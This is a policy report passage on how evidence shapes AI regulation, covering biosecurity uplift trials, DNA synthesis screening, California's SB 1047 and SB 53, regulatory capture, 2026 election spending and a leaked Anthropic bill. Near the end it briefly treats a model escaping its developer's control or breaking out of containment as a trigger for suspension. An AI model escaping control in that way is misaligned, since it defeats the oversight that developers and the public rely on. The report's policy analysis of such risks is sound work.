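Casper and colleagues also criticise an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others called for science- and evidence-based AI policy. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't list. A note was later added that some affiliations were missing, but it didn't name them. Readers should have known about these ties, but the article's argument has to be judged separately.

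The two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone some rules. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think limited understanding can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

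The remaining dispute is over how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms, and note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. Those promises are less reassuring for a small company that has made none. Another objection is that disclosure leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. Their reply assumes that policymakers judge evidence well, but the local officials in Spohn's survey hardly distinguished strong studies from weak ones.

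### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks without first agreeing on which risks matter. Most require developers to document information and share it with others. The table explains how the main types work and the limitations of each.

| Rule | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registering models with a government | Who is building advanced models, including unreleased ones | Whether a model is dangerous |
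| Disclosing tests and safety plans | Which dangers a developer looked for and what it found | Dangers it didn't look for |
| Reporting incidents | Failures and near misses in use | Risks that haven't yet caused an incident |
| Access for outside researchers | Flaws the developer overlooked or played down | Internal models, unless the access covers them |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Problems that staff know about and managers conceal | Problems nobody at the company noticed |

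Without duties to document risks, some evidence is never created. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company that must document its risks can't protect itself by staying silent. Documentation duties would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, so a careless assessment would itself count against the company.

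Researcher access often depends on a safe harbour, a promise that a developer won't sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. Casper and colleagues would require developers only to state whether they have such a policy. Bengio and colleagues write that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and that a new frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can't build their own to check a company's claims.

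Casper and colleagues counted that, as of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. American states have since adopted several more, some on the advice of Bommasani and colleagues. Their California report counts simulations and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harm. Researchers from many countries agreed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that reporting duties on frontier developers would greatly help their work. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious because the duties are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

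Biological risk is a hard test for these rules because publishing the evidence can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of AI assistance with weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore measure how much AI helps with similar but harmless procedures, developers withhold some results, and governments classify much of what they know about hostile states. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which summarised a *New York Times* analysis. Laboratory trials could not have produced that information, and outsiders can do little to check it. A government agency that received such reports in confidence could at least compare them across companies.

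### Warnings before measurements

The warnings of 2023 were mostly forecasts. In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. A month earlier, Soice and colleagues reported on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and obtained worrying information. The exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots added.

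In October, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. A separate threshold makes sense because a specialised model can be powerful in its field with far less computation than a general one. But computation also predicts capability less well in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively lightweight model, adjusted on detailed genetic data, can design new viruses that infect bacteria. A small model like that could stay below even the lower threshold.

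Until the next president revoked the order, the threshold covered a part of the field where safeguards are scarce. A survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

Controlled studies came after the order. Early in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND published a study in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

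Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, and gave a random half of each group a chatbot. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the chatbot raised the experts' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain didn't fit the fear that AI would mainly help novices.

Both studies measured marginal risk directly, because their comparison groups had ordinary internet access. Safety researchers and an AI company had supplied the evidence sceptics were asking for, and it supported the sceptics. But the evidence was weak. Bengio and colleagues point out that the early studies were small, had possibly unrepresentative participants and quickly became outdated. Both studies also tested only writing and planning, not laboratory work.

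### Safeguards without proof

In 2025 three leading developers added biological safeguards to new models without having shown that the models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the first of its models to need that level. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 Thinking as having "High capability" in biology, and Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after a test triggered an early warning. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they lacked definitive evidence of danger, but acted because they couldn't rule it out.

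Casado's test allows no new restrictions on a model until someone shows that it adds risk. The companies had reversed this burden of proof, requiring extra safeguards for a sufficiently capable model unless tests showed that it didn't need them. These safeguards included filters that block harmful questions and answers, a milder measure than banning a model.

Anthropic did have some positive evidence. In its own study, people using models without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet on harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. But the companies ran the tests, set the thresholds and chose the safeguards themselves. Their precautions also covered only their own products, and anyone can remove the protections from a model whose weights are public.

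### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of practical skill, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The LLMs were the best from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five standard laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

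The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 participants with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. Even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

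So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without chatbots and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17 percent).

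After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. More data would narrow the interval, but for now someone who requires proof of harm would oppose new restrictions because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, while someone who requires proof of safety would keep the safeguards because it reaches 2.62.

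The trial leaves out factors that could make the real risk lower or higher. Having to obtain materials and set up a laboratory might stop a real attacker, but participants had a fully equipped one. The researchers also paid participants to attend, so the trial couldn't show whether chatbots would lead more people to attempt an attack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Two of the funders, including an industry body, had a representative on the advisory board, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and controlled the design.

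The same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on difficult biology problems done entirely on a computer. Chatbots working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best help available. This result and Hong's can both be right, because chatbots can help a lot with problems on a screen and much less with a beginner's lab work. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot.

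### Were the early warnings overstated?

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that safety advocates had already hurt their cause by relying on biological risk. Leicht is not hostile to safety work, and is a specialist at KIRA, a think tank whose staff also contributed to the International AI Safety Report. He thinks that advocates usually hedged their claims in writing, but that officials remembered the most alarming scenarios from short meetings and press coverage, and that some decision-makers came to see the danger as more urgent than it was. When studies then suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, he writes, the advocates lost credibility.

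He names no official who stopped listening and cites no survey. Lofgren's letter fits his account, since she and her colleagues used the lack of evidence as an argument against SB 1047. Later events fit it less well, because the EU's code of practice, which covers biological weapons, and the three state laws on catastrophic harm all came afterwards. Any damage the warnings did to the advocates' reputation didn't keep biological risk out of the rules.

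One reply is that the warnings were about future models, and the evidence changed with later models. Amodei's forecast covered roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026. In that period, leading companies said they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices, and Zhang and colleagues measured a large effect on computer tasks. But Hong and colleagues tested models from the same period and found, at most, a modest benefit in the laboratory. The early forecasts were right that the models would improve quickly, but so far they look too confident about what beginners could do with them.

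The strongest evidence for a change since then comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND re-examined the laboratory notebooks and chatbot conversations from Hong's trial. In one task, 60 members of the chatbot group had requested materials, and the original coding recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the obstacle. But according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempts and 4 more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical step might have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

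Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they think a new trial might show a larger effect. That is reasonable, but the participants who chose the right materials were probably more capable than the others, which would make the practical step look easier than it is. Beginners can also make mistakes when following correct advice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

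Experts still disagree. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lab inexperience as a safeguard. In September 2026, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, described the effect of current chatbots on biological risk as relatively limited, but thought specialised biological models could change that.

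The same month, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who worked on Zhang's study, predicted a major disruption within a year, perhaps even a real bioweapon incident (Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A forecast with a date is useful because people can check it, but it carries the danger Leicht described. If the year passes quietly, some officials will discount the next warning, although a quiet year would be weak evidence that the risk was small.

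Leicht would have used the first policy window to build expert institutions, whose advice would carry weight once the risks became clearer. He admits this works only if the danger grows gradually enough to give warning. Britain has moved in the direction he recommends. According to Hindustan Times, it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026 with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab should be able to run better studies, but it will depend heavily on the companies whose models it examines.

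### Screening DNA orders

Some rules are useful however much chatbots add to the risk of a biological attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can check who their customers are and whether an order matches a dangerous organism. These checks hinder attackers whether they learned from a chatbot or a textbook. Concern about AI nevertheless helped advance the case for screening.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening went from voluntary industry practice to government action under successive administrations. Hopkins attributes this shift to biosecurity incidents, support from both parties on national security grounds, and an industry that wanted the requirements written down. As with safety frameworks, the companies already had a practice that lawmakers could adopt.

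On 5 November 2026 the US government made it a condition of federal research funding that scientists buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days (Wang 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reporting from an article in *Science*). Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

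The policy doesn't reach buyers without federal funding, who could include the lone attacker that the 2023 warnings described. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, calls on Congress to cover these buyers and says the legal text already exists. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to oversee the system, and Endy doubts that it will get enough money to do the work in time.

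## When industry organises: the race to regulate and California's two bills

The companies that make synthetic DNA wanted the government to put their existing practices in writing. AI developers are more divided. Some have asked for rules and others have fought nearly all of them, and since 2025 both camps have spent heavily on American elections. If researchers wait for firm evidence, the industry may by then be strong enough to block whatever they recommend.

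### A race between learning and lobbying

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. If legislators knew the best rule from the start, they could impose it before the industry grew strong. But nobody yet knows the best rule for AI, and Callander assumes that people learn about its harms mostly by using it. Wider use also makes the industry bigger and gives it more influence over politicians, so by the time legislators know which rule they want, companies may be able to block it.

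Collingridge observed that control gets harder as a technology spreads. Callander adds that the difficulty depends on the kind of industry, because wealth doesn't automatically turn into political power. He names four things that help an industry deliver votes: the number of people who depend on it for work, public sympathy, money, and supporters in places where the electoral system gives them weight. A rich industry with few employees and a bad reputation has less political power than its market value suggests.

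Companies that enter a market first can also use their political power to lobby for standards that suit their own methods, which gives later entrants a reason to copy those methods instead of trying something different. Callander regards this as pure waste. A safety standard written around the tests of two or three leading AI developers could similarly discourage new approaches to safety research.

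He proposes two remedies. The first is to give authority over AI to an independent agency, to keep market power out of policymaking. Politicians would find the agency hard to overrule because changing its mandate usually takes more than a bare majority. The second is to create a new agency early, or at least name one existing agency before companies can shop around for the friendliest, because the industry could come to influence the agency too. He asks how finance would look today if the US consumer finance regulator had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s.

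The other remedy is to shape the industry so that money, jobs and public goodwill are not concentrated in the same companies. Companies that disagree politically might also compete to inform lawmakers. But Callander cites a result from his own work with Li in which more market competition made it harder for a policymaker to learn what companies knew about harms, and he doesn't explain why competition would help in one case and hurt in the other. The chapter is a short piece of theory, and its one real example of an industry buying influence is cryptocurrency, the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

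### The race in numbers

A small model shows how the two speeds interact. It is this report's own illustration, not Callander's, and the numbers are invented. Let the chance that regulators know the right rule by year t be 1 − e^(−at), where a is the speed of learning. Let the chance that they can still impose it be e^(−bt), where b is the speed at which the industry gains the power to block them. If the two are independent,

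chance of success = (1 − e^(−at)) × e^(−bt)

Waiting helps as long as the gain in knowledge outweighs the loss of power. The two balance when e^(−at) = b / (a + b), so the best moment to act is

t = ln(1 + a/b) / a

With a = 0.5, regulators have a 39 percent chance of knowing the right rule after one year. With b = 0.25, they have a 22 percent chance of losing the power to impose it in that time.

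| Case | a | b | Best moment | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 years | 38% |
| Research doubles the speed of learning | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.6 years | 53% |
| Industry gains power twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 25% |
| Industry gains power half as fast | 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.2 years | 53% |

In this model, the best achievable chance of success depends only on the ratio of a, the speed of learning, to b, the growth of industry power, so doubling a raises it as much as halving b. An agency that can resist lobbying for twice as long therefore improves the chance as much as doubling the research effort, and it gives researchers twice as long to work as that doubling would. Small errors in timing matter little. At the model's starting values, acting after three years instead of the optimal 2.2 lowers the chance only from 38 to 37 percent, although acting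 after one year lowers it to 31 percent and waiting five years lowers it to 26.

The model gives regulators one attempt, whereas a real legislature can pass a modest rule and improve it later, which would favour starting sooner. Its regulators either know the right rule or don't, so it leaves out half-right rules and officials who are sure of a wrong one. Callander thinks learning depends on the industry's growth, which would tie a to b. The most important assumption for what follows is that the industry's power only grows.

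### SB 1047

The best-documented contest between safety researchers and an organised AI industry took place in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, sponsored the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Safety researchers were therefore directly involved in the bill, whereas METR had expected its ideas to reach lawmakers through companies.

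SB 1047 would have covered models above the compute and cost thresholds described earlier. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, keep the ability to shut it down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Unlike the law that followed, the bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

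Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier models belonged to the federal government. Open-model developers had more specific worries. A company that publishes its model's weights can't shut down other people's copies, and it might be held responsible for what those people did with them.

Academics were divided over the bill. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders to support it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it would punish developers for other people's misuse and discourage the release of open models, which university laboratories depend on. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications instead of a general technology. Li's and Ng's objections didn't depend on whether catastrophic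 risk was real, so better evidence of danger would not have answered them.

The legislature made concessions in August. It dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and mostly limited the attorney general's power to seek fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for changes along these lines in July, and later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large opponents did not change their position.

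Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds had been making this argument for months. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and puts its heavier duties only on large companies. This suggests that the focus on size was not the real obstacle to the first bill. The duties and the strength of the opposition had changed much more than the scope.

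### What the expert report explains

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state on frontier AI: Li, who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani and colleagues wrote most of the report, publishing a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, lead author on the 2023 proposal that mentioned 10^26.

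The report does not argue for or against any particular bill. One of its eight principles, illustrated with the early internet, is that early choices about a technology and its governance create lasting path dependencies. That is a reason to act soon, and it supplied an answer to those who wanted to wait for observed harm. The principle is less useful for choosing the early rule, because a weak first law can persist as easily as a strong one.

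The comparison below sets SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, against the law that replaced it.

| SB 1047 (2024) | In SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety plan | Survived |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Survived, with 15 days in most cases |
| Protect whistleblowers | Survived |
| Plan a public computing cluster for researchers | Survived |
| Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Lost |
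| Keep the ability to shut a model down | Lost |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Lost |
| Cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Lost |
| Fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Harm threshold of mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |

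On a model that cost $100 million in compute, the old first fine could have reached $10 million, ten times the new maximum.

The timing suggests that the expert report influenced the bill. Wiener began 2025 with a short version containing only the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, both consistent with the report's advice.

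The report can't have been the source of these ideas, however, because Wiener's SB 1047 had already contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues also named third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and public disclosure as key instruments. The legislature kept the last two and dropped third-party audits, which would have cost companies the most. New York's governor had commissioned no such report, yet she ended up with almost the same law as California's after bargaining over a stricter bill.

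The report's most likely contribution was political. It let a governor who had vetoed one safety bill sign another without admitting a mistake, and it gave the second bill the backing of a group that included a critic of the first. Weiss would have called much of this tactical use. This kind of leverage affects whether and how soon a law passes, but what the industry will tolerate seems to better explain the law's contents.

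Some of the lost provisions have returned elsewhere. Illinois enacted yearly audits in 2026, and federal proposals now address when the government may block a model. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had kept these ideas ready.

### Was this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules or regulators to its own benefit at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the term only when an outcome is contrary to the public interest and industry influence produced it. A good law that companies lobbied for therefore doesn't count.

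In January and February 2024, as Wiener was introducing SB 1047, researchers interviewed 17 experts about American policy on general-purpose AI. Most did not think regulatory capture had occurred yet. The majority feared weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three discussed using regulation to limit competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training runs cost a billion dollars.

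The interviews also covered the channels through which companies exert influence. These are the ones the experts mentioned most:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by warning of a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and partnerships in academia | 10 |
| Controlling what officials can find out | 9 |
| The prestige of company experts and executives | 7 |
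| The media | 7 |

One expert said that company safety policies, including Anthropic's, "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want lawmakers to codify the companies' existing practices, which would add little burden for them and force their rivals to do the same. Eighteen months later, SB 53 came fairly close to doing this.

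These counts show which channels experts noticed, but not which ones worked. The interviewer showed each expert a list of mechanisms, and the sample excluded anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also warn against declaring a debate captured while it is still going on.

By their definition, the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is hard to classify. Industry clearly influenced it, but whether the outcome hurt the public depends on how likely the harms are and how much SB 1047 would have hindered open research, questions that divided the academics. Industry seems to have narrowed the law without controlling it, since SB 53 passed even though the trade associations still opposed it.

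Wei and colleagues' recommendations resemble Callander's first remedy. They call for more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for AI research, so that officials don't have to rely on companies to explain the technology.

### Which research each party reads

Think tanks, as well as lobbyists, stand between studies and legislators. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, followed citations among about two million documents that more than 200 think tanks and about 100 government bodies published from 1998 to 2021. When government documents cited outside work that itself cited scientific papers, that work came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organisations. Much research therefore reaches officials after somebody else has selected and summarised it.

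The selection follows party lines. Congressional committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones when Republicans did. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as the other. The separation has grown, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cite their own side. An earlier study by Furnas and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, found that Democratic congressional committees cited scientific papers more often than Republican committees did, and that the two sides mostly cited different papers.

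Kim and colleagues also report, more encouragingly, that documents citing scientific research, particularly influential research, were less segregated by ideology and held more central places in the network. This is only a correlation. Think tanks that cite science may have been less partisan to begin with, and a central document may be one that opponents cite to attack it.

None of this concerns AI, and their data end in 2021. So far, AI safety has not split as clearly by party. In November 2026 House Democrats and Republicans formed a joint AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and a Republican legislator in Utah is promoting a bill much like California's. The subject could still become partisan as campaigns take it up. A think tank's influence on Congress would then depend on which party held the majority, and safety researchers who had worked only with one side's institutions would lose much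 of their audience whenever that side lost control.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In early 2024, interviewees described political donations as an important channel in only four of Wei's interviews. By the end of 2026, two rival networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had spent more than $110 million.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others. It wanted light federal regulation, and it copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a large fund, spending it against candidates who favour regulation and supporting allies in both parties. Public First formed months later to oppose it and to support stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and that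 Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections.

The main test came in June 2026, in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's frontier AI law as a state legislator. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the money alone doesn't explain the result. Other legislators could still conclude that writing an AI law makes a politician a target.

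After that race, the industry's side became more cautious. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

It is unclear from the results which network did better. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 held safe seats and had little record on AI. Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help. Technology investors also gave large sums outside the two networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, in a year when Democrats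 won both chambers.

Voters had turned against the industry for reasons that had little to do with safety research. An exit poll found that two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, and NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres. People were angry about electricity, land and jobs as well as hacking by AI systems. In Callander's terms, the industry had money but lacked sympathy. It was also divided, as he had hoped, though no regulator had broken it up. The toy model's assumption that industry power keeps growing did not hold in 2026.

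Even an unpopular industry can block a law. A Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the election that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. The president, who has promised not to "stifle" AI, would still have to sign the bill.

### One national rule or many

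American safety researchers have had most of their legislative success in the states, so a federal law that overrode state laws could undo much of it. Such a law can set a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more than Congress does, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws.

The industry sought federal limits on state AI laws without any federal rules to replace them. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote removed an obstacle to SB 53, whose drafters added its main duties the same month.

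The administration then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, and cut off part of a federal broadband grant to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency has this power. By late November, neither route had led a court to strike down a state AI law. Pressure can still work without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase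 State AI* (2026).

Companies' main complaint is the cost of following many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on his assumption that the standard would speed up AI adoption. State laws on frontier safety differ less than one would expect from the number of bills, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's text.

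Supporters of state laws reply that states can experiment and respond quickly. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill was modelled on similar ideas, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as fraud and children's safety to the states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His own bill covers safety protocols and incident reports, so the line is harder to draw than he suggested.

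After the election the same House proposal moved towards a federal floor. In November its Democratic author, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Under a floor, somebody would have to decide which of two differently worded duties is more protective, and companies would still face most of the variation between states that they complain about.

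### A company writes a bill

Anthropic had been the AI developer most willing to support regulation, so its proposal for a federal law attracted close attention when Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October 2026. The company had been showing the draft to a few congressional offices. It was based on a framework Anthropic published in June, which covered developers that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

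The draft required these developers to test their models, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could stop a model only in narrow circumstances, and doing so would take four steps. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists the conditions as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

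1. The Commerce Department determines that such a risk exists.
2. It asks a federal court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and makes the case itself.
3. The court decides without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators, and weighs the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public.
4. If the court agrees, it orders the suspension. No other federal agency may suspend the model.

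The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, argued that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than existing law does. States would lose the power to suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe, while the federal government would face a very high bar. He objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering labs the easiest audits at the lowest price.

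Another objection was that the rules would be hard to tighten later. The draft gave the Commerce Department no authority to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and it would have overridden state law, so only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. On the scales used earlier in this report, its duties would have been modest and hard to change.

Bullock was still among the milder critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. He thought its emergency powers and its provision for new rules were weaker than those in the bill already before the House, but said that someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they distrusted the executive branch. Anthropic had reason to distrust it. The administration had barred the company from Pentagon work in February, and in June had forced it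 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Cimino described the draft as an early translation of the June framework into legal language. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can in urgent cases of workplace or chemical danger, but he called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted safeguards against its abuse. Some members of Congress would refuse any bill that didn't limit state regulation. Cimino also pointed to improvements, including a power for courts to halt a model's use inside the company and a duty to report models that break out of containment.

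Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are a poor comparison, since a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The two sides disagree largely about whether it is worse for a government to halt a safe model for political reasons or to move too slowly to halt a dangerous one. Model tests can help estimate the risk of the second error, but not of the first.

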